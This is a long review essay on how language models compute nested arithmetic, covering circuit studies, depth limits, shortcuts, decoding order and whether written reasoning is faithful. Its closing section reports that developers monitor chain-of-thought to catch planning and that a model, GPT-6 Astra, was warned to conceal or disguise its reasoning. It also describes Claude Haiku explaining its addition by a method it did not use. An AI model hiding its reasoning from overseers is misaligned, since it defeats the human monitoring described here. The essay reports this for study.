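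Li and colleagues call an important head late if its strongest outgoing connection leads to an MLP at the last position, and early otherwise. The late heads are mostly in layers 23 to 37 and bring the numbers to the last position. The early heads are all before layer 28 and move information among the earlier tokens.

Some of these heads specialise. An early head, head 17 in layer 16, links the operator and the numbers of a multiplication. It matters most in expressions with ×, followed by those with ÷. Another early head passes the second number in a bracket to the closing parenthesis. A late head, head 17 in layer 32, carries the numbers of additions and subtractions to the last position, but its score for multiplication and division is zero or negative.

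The same pattern holds more widely. Li and colleagues sorted the expressions by their pair of operators and found that the sets of important heads overlapped most among expressions that shared addition or subtraction, among those that shared multiplication, and among those that shared division. This is good evidence that Qwen routes numbers differently for different operations, but it doesn't show that the model ranks one operation above another. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that each operation relies partly on its own neurons.

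The evidence that early heads parse the expression is weaker. Li and colleagues infer these heads' roles mainly from which tokens they attend to. For example, one head in the first layer attends to the words "operations" and "specified", and they take this as a sign that it processes the instruction. Neither word is in the instruction printed in the appendix, so they must have used another prompt as well.

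They also replaced the early heads' outputs with those from a run on a different expression, and the operands became harder to read at their own positions. They conclude that the MLPs need these heads to represent the operands properly. But early heads that merely join digits would give the same result. In Qwen, the number 523 takes up three positions, and the vector at the 3 can represent the whole number only if some head brings the 5 and the 2 there.

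### Three groups of expressions

The behavior of the intermediate result differs between forms. Li and colleagues sorted the 32 forms by how easily the intermediate result could be read at the last position across layers.

| Group | What happens to the intermediate result | Forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it rises, then fades as the final result rises further | (a + b) + c, (a − b) + c, (a × b) + c, a + (b + c), a + (b − c), a + (b × c), a + (b ÷ c), a − (b × c), a ÷ (b + c) |
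| 2 | it rises only together with the final result | (a − b) − c, (a − b) × c, (a − b) ÷ c, (a × b) − c, (a × b) × c, (a × b) ÷ c, (a ÷ b) + c, (a ÷ b) × c, (a ÷ b) ÷ c, a × (b + c), a × (b − c), a × (b × c), a × (b ÷ c), a ÷ (b − c), a ÷ (b × c), a ÷ (b ÷ c) |
| 3 | it hardly changes | (a + b) − c, (a + b) × c, (a + b) ÷ c, (a ÷ b) − c, a − (b + c), a − (b − c), a − (b ÷ c) |

In the nine forms in group 1, the intermediate result appears first and the final result then replaces it, as tree-order evaluation at the last position would predict. Six of these forms have brackets on the right, so the intermediate result is not the one that a left-to-right procedure would compute first. The trends also held when Li and colleagues reworded the problems as questions, pairs of equations and stories about a share price, although the final results were harder to read in the stories.

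Expressions like 4 + (3 × 5) are in group 1, so the intermediate result, 15, should appear and then fade. Expressions like (4 + 3) × 5 are in group 3, where the intermediate result, here 7, is barely detectable. The tool can detect a + b in (a + b) + c, so a general inability to read sums doesn't fully explain this. Qwen may be using distribution, which would produce 20 and 15 instead of 7, but Li and colleagues didn't look for those products.

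They may also have taken readings at the wrong positions. They took them at the numbers and at the last position, but not at the closing parenthesis, the first position where the input establishes that 4 + 3 is a unit. One of their own early heads moves a number to that position. The missing readings also weaken their claim that the model doesn't work step by step from one token to the next.

Moving the brackets can change an expression's group without changing its answer. For any three numbers, (a + b) − c equals a + (b − c), but the first is in group 3 and the second in group 1. One explanation is that Qwen computes b − c first in both. A search for a + b in the first form would then find nothing, while a search for b − c in the second would find it. Looking for both values in both forms would test this. If b − c turned up in each, the brackets would not be controlling the order.

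Li and colleagues report that the position of the brackets made little difference to which MLPs were important, and conclude that the same components parse brackets wherever they are. This conclusion doesn't follow, because their scores can't detect components that respond only to brackets. Similar maps of components are also weak evidence of a shared function. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied EAP-IG to six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and found that the circuits consisted of largely the same MLPs whether or not the tasks were related.

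Group 2, the largest, is the hardest to interpret. The two steps may happen too close together to distinguish in the readings. Some of the overlap could also come from items whose two results are equal, as in 1 × (4 + 3). If the researchers drew evenly from all the permitted values of a × (b + c), more than a third of the items would multiply by 1. But (a + b) × c would have just as many such items, and its intermediate result hardly rises, so these items can't be the main explanation unless the researchers sampled the two forms differently.

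### Knocking out the late heads

Li and colleagues used longer expressions of the form (a − b) + (c − d) to test whether the final result depends on intermediate results. They avoided multiplication and division because Qwen did poorly on expressions of this length with those operations. The two differences usually became readable at around layer 32 and the final result at around layer 36. Li and colleagues then took the late heads that matter most to either the layer 33 MLP or the layer 36 MLP, and replaced their outputs with those from a run on a different expression. The table shows how often each value was readable afterwards.

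| Heads replaced | a − b | c − d | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| top 16 for layer 33 | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| top 32 for layer 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| top 16 for layer 36 | 50% | 44% | 26% |
| top 32 for layer 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Replacing the heads for layer 33 made all three values harder to read, while replacing those for layer 36 affected only the final result. Li and colleagues conclude that the model needs the intermediate results from layer 33 to produce the final result in layer 36. They support this by reporting that the layer 33 MLP is the most important positive input to the layer 36 MLP.

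The numbers don't establish this. The heads for layer 33 bring in operands, and replacing some operands with numbers from another expression would also disrupt a procedure that combined all four at once, with a plus or minus sign on each. The sizes of the drops don't fit this account well either. With 16 heads replaced, c − d was readable almost as often as before and a − b moderately less often, yet the rate for the final result fell by 54 percentage points. The final result must depend on something else these heads supply besides readable differences.

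Li and colleagues also report no random control for ablating their 16 or 32 heads. Removing any large set of components may do some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each ablation with one that removes an equally large random set of the same kinds of component.

The strongest reason for doubt is in their appendix, which shows that the two most important heads for layer 33 attend to b and d, and the two most important for layer 36 attend to a and c. If the model had already computed the brackets in (9 − 5) + (3 − 1) by layer 33, it would only have to add 4 and 2, and would no longer need the 9 and the 3. But it seems to retrieve both of them afterwards. That looks more like a calculation that brings in −5 and −1 first, then 9 and 3.

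Other heads may of course have delivered the 9 and the 3 earlier, or the model may have worked out 9 − 5 at the position of the 5, where a head could collect the finished 4. Patching could distinguish these possibilities from a late fetch:

1. Run the model on (8 − 4) + (3 − 1) and save the vector at the last position after layer 33.
2. Insert it at the same point in a run on (9 − 5) + (3 − 1).

Both expressions have the intermediate results 4 and 2 and the answer 6. If the later layers only add the intermediate results, the answer will stay at 6. If they fetch the first number again, they may combine the 9 with the 4 subtracted in the other run and produce 9 − 4 + 2 = 7.

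### Similar to human thinking, or different?

The abstract describes the dependence on intermediate results as similar to human thinking, while the introduction calls it a different form of reasoning. The inconsistency may arise because Li and colleagues make two comparisons. They see a similarity in the order of the layers, since an intermediate result appears in earlier layers and the final result in later ones. But they also see a difference, because the model does not finish one part of the expression at one token and then move on to the next.

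The first of these is a poor standard, since the order of operations doesn't specify where in a model each step should happen. The second is more relevant, but the similarity holds for only nine of the 32 forms. A person who solves (4 + 3) × 5 by the school method has to get 7 before 35, and Qwen shows no sign of doing this. In the one expression tested with knockouts, the model also seems to return to numbers that a person would already have used. The data support "different" better than "similar", although tree-order evaluation remains a reasonable explanation for the nine forms in group 1.

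### Training the high-scoring components harder

Li and colleagues also used their scores to improve small models. Fine-tuning normally uses one learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes the model's weights. Their causal-effect-driven fine-tuning gives each head or MLP its own:

learning rate = full rate × (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on expressions with two or three operations and tested it on longer ones. All values were single digits, so random guessing would get about 10% right. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with "precise tuning" from *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024). Precise tuning trains only the components most involved in calculation, sometimes as few as 32 of 1,024 attention heads.

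| Method | 4 operations | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| precise tuning | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| causal-effect-driven | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

The method also beat ordinary fine-tuning in four other small Qwen and Llama models, though by as little as three or four percentage points on the longest expressions. This suggests that the scores identify components worth training. But the method also lowers most of the learning rates, which can help by itself. When the full rate was doubled, ordinary fine-tuning fell to about 12%, close to guessing, while the causal-effect-driven version still reached 69% on four operations. At a fifth of the main rate, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse, so lower learning rates probably don't explain all of the improvement. Assigning the same set of learning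 rates to components at random would show how much the scores contribute.

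## How depth and training shape the procedure

The studies so far use small expressions. For example, (4 + 3) × 5 has two operations, and a 28-layer model has more than enough layers to do one after the other. In (((4 + 3) × 5) + 2) × 6, each operation after the first needs the result of the one before it, so a model that works up the expression tree one level at a time needs at least one layer for each of the four levels. A 32-layer model working this way could not finish an expression with 40 levels.

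That doesn't prove the model must fail, because it might not have to evaluate the expression level by level. For example, a sum of 50 numbers can contain dozens of nested brackets, but a model could still add all the signed numbers at once. It is harder to determine whether every deep expression has a similar shortcut.

### Why a fixed number of layers is not enough

Under one widely believed assumption, the answer is no. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied expressions with brackets and all four operations. Their numbers wrap around at a prime, so every value is a single token. Their proof compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in levels, and it uses two classes of problems:

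- TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels, however long the input. Their threshold gates take any number of inputs and output 1 if enough of them are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the input length.
- NC<sup>1</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates if the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the input length.

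The argument has three steps:

1. A TC<sup>0</sup> circuit can do anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers does in one forward pass. Feng and colleagues take this from earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal. It assumes that the model's width grows at most polynomially with the input length n, and that each number inside the model has only about log n bits.
2. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. True-or-false formulas are among the hardest problems in that class, and arithmetic can imitate them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" is x × y, and "not x" is 1 − x.
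3. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could evaluate expressions of every length, TC<sup>0</sup> would therefore contain all of NC<sup>1</sup>. If the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

The limit on precision matters less given a later result, cited in *Let Me Think!* (2025), that TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can approximate any transformer with a fixed number of layers to within a tiny error.

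The assumption that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ was still unproved in August 2026, and a later result on circuits doesn't settle it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI proof from November 2026 implies that checking a list of n elements for duplicates takes at least n(log n)<sup>a</sup> gates, for some positive a. TC<sup>0</sup> circuits may use far more gates than that, and they can find duplicates by comparing every pair at once. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites limits on multi-layer transformers that Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 without an unproved assumption of this kind, but those limits concern chains of functions, not arithmetic expressions.

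Parity, which asks whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC<sup>0</sup>, so the TC<sup>0</sup> limit on constant-depth transformers doesn't exclude it. Pan and colleagues nevertheless give parity as an example of a problem that such a transformer can't solve.

The theorem doesn't apply to three-operand sums either. It shows that a model with any given number of layers must fail at some expression length, but it doesn't specify that length. As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, a wide enough model can handle any fixed length by collecting the whole expression at the last position and mapping it to the answer with one MLP. The theorem also doesn't cover plain sums, however long, because TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can add any list of numbers, so lack of depth can't explain why a model gets 9 − 4 + 2 wrong.

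Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on expressions with four, five or six operators, using a million expressions of each length. Three-layer models were almost perfect when they wrote out their steps. Models that had to answer directly did much worse, even with five layers. Their accuracy usually rose with more layers and fell with longer expressions. These results fit the theorem but don't confirm it, since a larger or better-trained model might be able to solve expressions this short directly.

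Writing out intermediate steps avoids the depth limit because the model runs another forward pass for each token it writes. Feng and colleagues proved that, with these steps, five layers are enough for expressions of any length.

### Chained sums and the order of the premises

Depth limits what a model can do, but its training determines which of the possible procedures it learns. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chained sums such as

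m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22

and asked for the last variable without written steps. The arithmetic wrapped around at 23, which kept every number to one token. Training problems had one to five steps. The test set left out any problem whose earlier steps repeated those of a training problem, so the model couldn't simply recall intermediate results.

When the premises always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every test problem with up to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven.

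Patching suggests that it did so step by step. When Lin and colleagues changed the first number, the effect appeared mostly at the end of each step, and it reached later steps in deeper layers. They then tested the effect of the intermediate result separately from that of its operands, which few studies of mixed expressions do. In "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5", d is 15. Changing this to "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" alters the numbers but keeps d at 15, whereas "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4" makes it 9. From the end of the second step onwards, patching had much less effect when d stayed the same, so the later steps depended more on the value of d than on the numbers used to compute it.

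When Lin and colleagues trained the model on the same problems with the premises shuffled, accuracy now depended on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in z = 11 − m. The table shows the results on shuffled test problems.

| Steps | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
| 5 | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

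Random guessing would score about 4%. Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shortcut in which the model adds the numbers, with the signs written in front of them, without working out any variable. For the chain above, the shortcut gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. If the middle equation is z = 11 − m, the correct answer is still 22, because m is 11 and z is 0. But the minus sign now comes before a variable, so the shortcut ignores it and gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 after wrapping around.

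In this study, the model trained on a fixed order computed step by step, and the shortcut came from training on shuffled premises. Pan and colleagues' summary of the study mistakenly links the shortcut to fixed templates. The fixed order does make the task easier, because each variable always comes from the step just before and the model never has to look for it.

The difficult chain, written as a single expression, is 11 − (16 − 5) + 22, which has a minus sign before the bracket. A test set containing only expressions like (16 − 5) − 11 + 22 would not reveal the shortcut.

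Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in four large models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both of the later equations subtracted a variable. It scored higher than that on nine-step problems where no equation subtracted a variable, so the number of steps can't explain the drop. The shortcut might explain it, but keeping track of reversed signs is difficult under any procedure. The evidence for the shortcut would be much stronger if most of the wrong answers matched the value it produces.

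### Combining steps in a different tree

A model that takes one step per layer can't follow a sequence of 100 steps in 12 layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies how models handle such sequences, using a task that resembles the shell game. The model reads a series of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give the arrangement after each one. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, mostly starting from Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

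The final arrangement depends on the order of the rearrangements but not on how they are grouped. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. However, a model can compute the combined effect of steps 3 and 4 before it has computed where steps 1 and 2 left the cups.

Li, Guo and Andreas found two procedures, and both use this freedom. In the associative algorithm, each layer combines neighbouring stretches:

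combined effect of the last 2<sup>k</sup> steps, after layer k = effect of the earlier half, followed by effect of the later half

The first layer combines steps into groups of two, the second into groups of four and the third into groups of eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 steps, because 2<sup>7</sup> is 128.

The parity-associative algorithm begins with a simpler calculation. Any rearrangement takes either an odd or an even number of swaps, and a model can tell whether the whole sequence is odd or even by counting the odd rearrangements in it. This rules out half of the possible arrangements. The model then narrows down the rest with a tree like the associative algorithm's.

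To tell the two apart, the researchers predicted what several tools would show for each. In the patching test, they changed the first rearrangement to make the model's answer wrong. They then restored the original vectors at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position, and checked whether the right answer returned.

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for odd or even | fails, or works only in the last layer | works from an early layer |
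| Patching | the stretch to restore grows exponentially with depth | the same, plus a region where restoring brings back only half the effect |
| Longer sequences | parity and arrangement go wrong at the same length | parity stays right for longer |
| Early attention heads | no preference for odd steps | some attend to the odd steps |

The different tests of each model all indicated the same learned procedure. None of the models showed signs of going through the sequence one step at a time. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model must show these patterns if it uses the algorithm, but that the patterns don't prove it does.

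Training strongly influenced which algorithm a model learned, while model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had already been trained on text and the parity-associative one if they hadn't. Sometimes changing only the order of the training data switched the algorithm. Training models to predict odd or even first pushed them towards the parity-associative algorithm, which generally performed worse on longer sequences.

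These results don't transfer directly to arithmetic, because regrouping 9 − 4 − 2 changes its value. But a model could regroup the operations instead of the numbers. In ((4 + 3) × 5) + 2, the steps after the 4 are "add 3", "multiply by 5" and "add 2". Together they turn any starting number x into 5x + 17, so a model could combine them first and then compute 5 × 4 + 17 = 37. It would get the right answer without producing the intermediate values 7 or 35. None of the studies described here tested for this procedure. A researcher who probed for the 7 wouldn't find it, and might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the answer.

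### Using the same layer again

Belinda Li suggests in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) that adding layers would let models build deeper trees. Running the same layer repeatedly also adds depth. Huginn repeats a block of layers but showed no clear sign of hidden steps. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports far more success with a tiny transformer designed for nested expressions.

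Their model has a single layer and, for arithmetic, only 924 trainable parameters. On each pass it

1. counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested parts;
2. restricts attention to the tokens within each of those parts;
3. computes all their values at once, writes each value at the position of its operator and clears the surrounding tokens.

The procedure stops when no brackets remain. For ((2 + 3) × 4), the first pass gives (5 × 4) and the second gives 0, because the task keeps only the last digit of 20.

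Ito and colleagues trained this model on expressions with one or two levels and tested it on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. It got every one right, including an expression with 18,085 tokens. All ten training runs succeeded. The same design also reached 100% on true-or-false formulas and on ListOps, a set of nested operations such as taking the maximum or minimum of several digits.

Layer reuse alone doesn't explain this. Ito and colleagues trained ordinary layer-reusing transformers on the same shallow expressions, using three ways of encoding token positions. With each encoding, only one in five training runs learned the arithmetic. At depth 3, one level deeper than the training expressions, those runs got between 10% and 23% right, where chance is 10%.

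The successful model generalises because its designers built most of tree-order evaluation into it. It learned during training which tokens open and close a group and what each operation does, but the design already specified that the deepest parts come first. Brackets surround every operation, so the model doesn't need a rule that × comes before +. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that inferring the grouping without brackets would be a different problem. The model also treats the two operands as interchangeable, which works for addition and multiplication but not for subtraction.

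### Filling in the answer in any order

All the models discussed so far that write more than one token do so from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with every position of its answer hidden and fills them in over several passes, in any order, so it can write the value of an inner bracket before or after the value of the whole expression. The usual method, confidence decoding, fills in whichever position the model is most certain about.

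Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested whether this leads to a sensible order. They began with sums of two 32-digit numbers, which are difficult when a carry passes through a long run of digit pairs that each add up to 9. When the run had at least 28 pairs, a small model solved every sum if it had to fill in the digits from right to left, but only 99.2% if it followed its own confidence.

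The gap was larger in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained on ordinary text. It failed on 8.5% of 200 such sums with confidence decoding and on none when decoding from right to left, so choosing the order by confidence caused the errors. The small models typically erred by filling in the digit just above a long run too early and guessing the carry from the nearby digits.

Kim and No tested nested expressions using ListOps, with the model writing the value of every operation. They trained an eight-layer model on 200,000 expressions with up to five levels, then compared confidence decoding with an order that completes each level before the next. They also compared ordinary training, which hides random positions, with two methods that bring training closer to confidence decoding. PAPL gives more weight to positions that are already easy for the model. PUMA trains on partly completed answers,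 using the model's confidence to choose which positions to fill in.

| Training | 5 levels, by confidence | 5 levels, inner values first | 6 levels, by confidence | 6 levels, inner values first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random positions | 99.6% | 99.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| PAPL | 46.6% | 47.8% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
| PUMA | 83.0% | 78.2% | 20.3% | 18.3% |

Here the decoding order made no consistent difference, and most of the harm came from training. Writing the inner values first is explicit tree-order evaluation, but it didn't help the model with a sixth level. The model may still need inner values even though confidence decoding reached 99.6%. It may compute them internally on each pass before writing them, or confidence decoding may already tend to fill them in first because the inner operations are easier. Recording the order in which the model filled in the values would help distinguish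 these explanations.

### What to vary in a test

A tester can vary an expression's depth while keeping its symbols the same. For example, ((4 + 3) × 5) + 2 has three levels of operations, while (4 + 3) × (5 + 2) has two. If a model evaluates level by level, the final result should tend to appear in a later layer for the first expression. The comparison needs many sets of numbers because some products are harder to compute than others. The tester can also use longer expressions to check how the number of layers needed grows. It should grow in proportion to the number of levels if the model evaluates them one at a time, but by only about one layer for each doubling in length if the model combines neighbouring operations.

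Tests should vary the order of presentation separately from the grouping. (4 + 3) × 5 and 5 × (4 + 3) have the same intermediate result, but the model can compute the 7 before it reads the 5 only in the first expression. If a procedure appears in only one of them, it may depend on the layout. Half of the subtractions should have the bracket after the minus sign, as in 11 − (16 − 5), to detect the shortcut that Lin and colleagues found.

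Researchers who train their own models should repeat the training with different starting weights and data orderings, because a single run might show only one of two procedures that the same design can learn. They can also leave one type of expression out of the training data, such as those that subtract a bracket, and test whether the model still groups it correctly. Researchers who use public models can test several families instead, but this is a weaker substitute because the families differ in many ways at once.

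In the diffusion models that Kim and No trained, every position receives information from both directions, so the vector at the + in 4 + 3 × 5 can reflect the multiplication that follows. A probe there could therefore test precedence fairly, which it can't do in a model where each position receives information only from earlier ones.

Finally, a model with a known procedure is useful for checking probes and patching methods. After one pass over ((2 + 3) × 4), Ito and colleagues' model holds a 5 at the position of the +. A method that can't find that 5 is unlikely to be reliable in a model whose procedure is unknown.

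## What the tests say about trusting a model's reasoning

People who ask how a model evaluates (4 + 3) × 5 usually care about more than (4 + 3) × 5. They want to know whether to rely on the model for expressions that nobody has checked. The argument for looking inside runs roughly like this:

1. A record of right answers covers only the expressions in the record.
2. A procedure also determines the answers to expressions outside it.
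3. Tree-order evaluation gives the right value for every expression.
4. The model uses tree-order evaluation.
5. So the model will be right on new expressions, and we have better grounds for thinking so than the record alone provides.

A limited record is sometimes enough. A tester can run all 729 expressions of the form a + b × c with operands from 1 to 9, and knowing the model's procedure then adds nothing to our confidence in those answers. People can also reasonably rely on things they don't understand, as long as the next case resembles the earlier ones. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of steam engines, which people knew to work long before they understood the mechanics. The procedure matters when there are too many cases to check, or when the new ones differ from the old.

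Tree-order evaluation always gives the right value as long as every operation is correct. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) had models write out short calculations step by step, as a pupil would. Llama 3.2 3B got the whole solution right on only 38% of three-step problems. Most of the small models that Quirke and colleagues trained were almost never wrong, even though they used carry labels that no school teaches. So whether a model's procedure resembles a human one doesn't settle how reliable it is.

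The premise that the model uses tree-order evaluation is harder to defend, because the evidence for it also comes from a sample. Li and colleagues could see an intermediate result rise and fade in expressions like (a + b) + c, but hardly at all in (a + b) × c. A researcher who had tested only the first form and assumed that the model treats the second the same way would have been extrapolating from the cases tested, just like someone who looks only at the model's answers.

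Knowing a model's procedure helps testers predict where errors will fall. For example, the shortcut that Lin and colleagues found should fail when a minus sign comes before a variable, so a tester who knows this can check those cases first. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) traces the hope of making such predictions back to early work on transformer circuits, which aimed to anticipate problems in future models. Finding a bad procedure is more informative than finding a good one, because one known flaw is enough to predict failures, but a sound procedure on the tested expressions doesn't guarantee success on the rest.

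### When the model writes its steps

Most people who use a model for arithmetic let it write out its work, so they can see a procedure without examining the model's internals. That procedure may not be what produces the answer, and the study by Kudo and colleagues is the most direct attempt to test whether it is for arithmetic.

Kudo and colleagues used addition and subtraction problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which all values were single digits. The problems had five levels of difficulty. Each prompt included three solved examples to show the model how to lay out its steps. For the problem above, it would restate the equations, write B = 5, substitute the 5 into the first equation and finish with A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 others for testing.

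The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give the best accuracy any probe reached for the requested variable, before and after the model started writing.

| Level | Example | Steps needed | Before writing | While writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
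| 4 | as level 3, plus an unused C = 4 + 5 | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The pattern was much the same on level 3 in all nine models tested, which came from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families and had 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before a model started writing, the probes recovered its final answer 17.8 to 26% of the time. Five models scored exactly 17.8%, probably because the probes had found nothing and were guessing the most common digit. The value of B, which takes only one addition, was easier to recover, at 29 to 67%. On level 4, the probes never recovered the unused C more than 44% of the time, so Qwen doesn't seem to work out every variable in case it needs it.

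An earlier version of the same study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded instead that models solve one-step subproblems before they start writing. Its probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered B before the written steps 99.7% of the time, against 50.5% in the final version. The most likely reason for the change is that the final version kept the sums in the training problems out of the test problems. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two single-digit numbers have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would cover practically all of them, and a probe could learn the result of each. The 50.5% in the final version may reflect a partial calculation by the model, or the probe may be doing some of the addition itself.

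### Do the written steps cause the answer?

Kudo and colleagues patched activations from a run on one level 3 problem into a run on another, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the written steps could switch the final answer to that of the first problem, but patching the problem statement had little effect.

The influence was also quite local. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the patches that mattered were in the preceding step, "B = 5", not in "B = 2 + 3". The model was apparently copying the result it had written down rather than adding 2 and 3 again.

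However, this result is partly due to the experiment's design. The written steps restate the problem's equations, and the researchers kept that text fixed while they patched. The model can therefore get the 2 and the 3 from the restated "B = 2 + 3" instead of the original. We'd expect the problem statement to have weak influence in this setup even if the model had computed something in advance.

An experiment in the 2024 version fills some of the gap. When the researchers patched the end of B's equation in the problem statement and let Qwen write freely, it wrote steps for the other problem and gave that problem's answer every time. When they applied the same patch but made the model keep the original steps, the answer never changed. So the problem statement influences which steps the model writes, but if the steps conflict with the patched activations, the answer follows the steps.

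Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is faithful in this setting, meaning that the answer comes from the steps. This seems sound for these problems. However, they set aside whether the model's state before writing determines the steps, so the result doesn't rule out a model that reaches a conclusion early and then writes steps that lead to it.

It also provides little evidence about precedence, because the problems contain no multiplication or brackets and the solved examples show which equation to work out first. A model that follows the examples can carry out a given order, but it might not choose that order without them.

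When the solved examples went straight to the answer, Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of level 3 problems right, compared with 99.5% when it wrote only the two results. It can therefore solve most of these problems without writing steps, but when it does write them, it appears to use them. So showing that a model could have done without its written steps doesn't show that it ignored them.

In many of Llama 3.2 3B's errors on level 3, the probe recovered the correct value of B from the model's internal state at an earlier token, but the model then wrote a different digit. Kudo and colleagues don't know why. The later steps would then start from the wrong number, and the written reasoning would accurately show how the model reached a wrong answer.

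### When the model describes what it did

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, calculated 36 + 59. They also asked the model to explain how it got 95, and its response described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace, however, shows two parallel paths and no carry.

The explanation describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, but not the way the model did it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own way of adding to predict the next token. Nothing in this training makes the model's explanation match the method it uses.

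This rules out the easiest way to test whether a model follows the order of operations, which is to ask it. If a model worked out (4 + 3) × 5 by adding 20 and 15, its answer would probably still be that it did the brackets first, because that is the rule in textbooks. The answer would show little more than that the model can recite the rule.

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. People sometimes cite this example as evidence that written reasoning in general plays no part in producing answers, but it doesn't show that. In the problems that Kudo and colleagues used, the text came before the answer, and changing the activations at that text changed the answer. If Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before giving its result, it could have used the 15 and the 1 to produce later tokens, and patching could test whether it did.

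Both kinds of text can also describe one level of a calculation accurately and leave out another. Suppose a model writes "36 + 59 = 95, and 95 × 3 = 285", and the 285 really does depend on the written 95. The text is then faithful about the steps, but it doesn't show how the model got 95 from 36 and 59, which it did inside a forward pass, perhaps by the same two paths. A reader can check each step in a chain of thought but can't tell from the text how the model computed it.

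Whether the written steps are faithful to how the model reached its answer hardly matters for checking the arithmetic, because if every step is correct, the answer is correct. Faithfulness becomes important when a reader wants to know something else, such as why the model did something or what it will do next.

### How much a model can do without writing

Developers increasingly read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it shouldn't. This works best on tasks that take more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows, because the model then has to write out some of the work, where a person or another model can read it. The more a model can work out without writing, the less its written reasoning can rule out such a plan.

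Arithmetic is a convenient way to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything, because a tester can count the operations. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, got nearly half of the expressions with five to seven operations right without written steps, well beyond the two operations in most of the internal studies. Redwood Research separately tested how well models solve easy competition-style maths problems without written steps. It treats this ability as a proxy for opaque reasoning, which it considers a key risk factor for scheming (a model pursuing aims that it hides from the people overseeing it). It reports the results as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. Opus 4.5 itself estimated these times for a typical entrant in a selective American school competition, so the horizons are rougher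 than a plain percentage.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December statement of plans from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This comparison doesn't count arithmetic steps, so it can't provide a new number to replace Opus 4.5's five to seven. But it does mean that older figures should be treated as a lower bound on what the strongest models can now do without writing out their reasoning.

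A model's written reasoning may also be hard to rely on because the model is hiding how it actually reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to conceal or disguise its reasoning, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. Astra could not yet do this consistently on more complicated problems, though it was improving. We would expect this if models still need to write out some of their working to solve hard problems.

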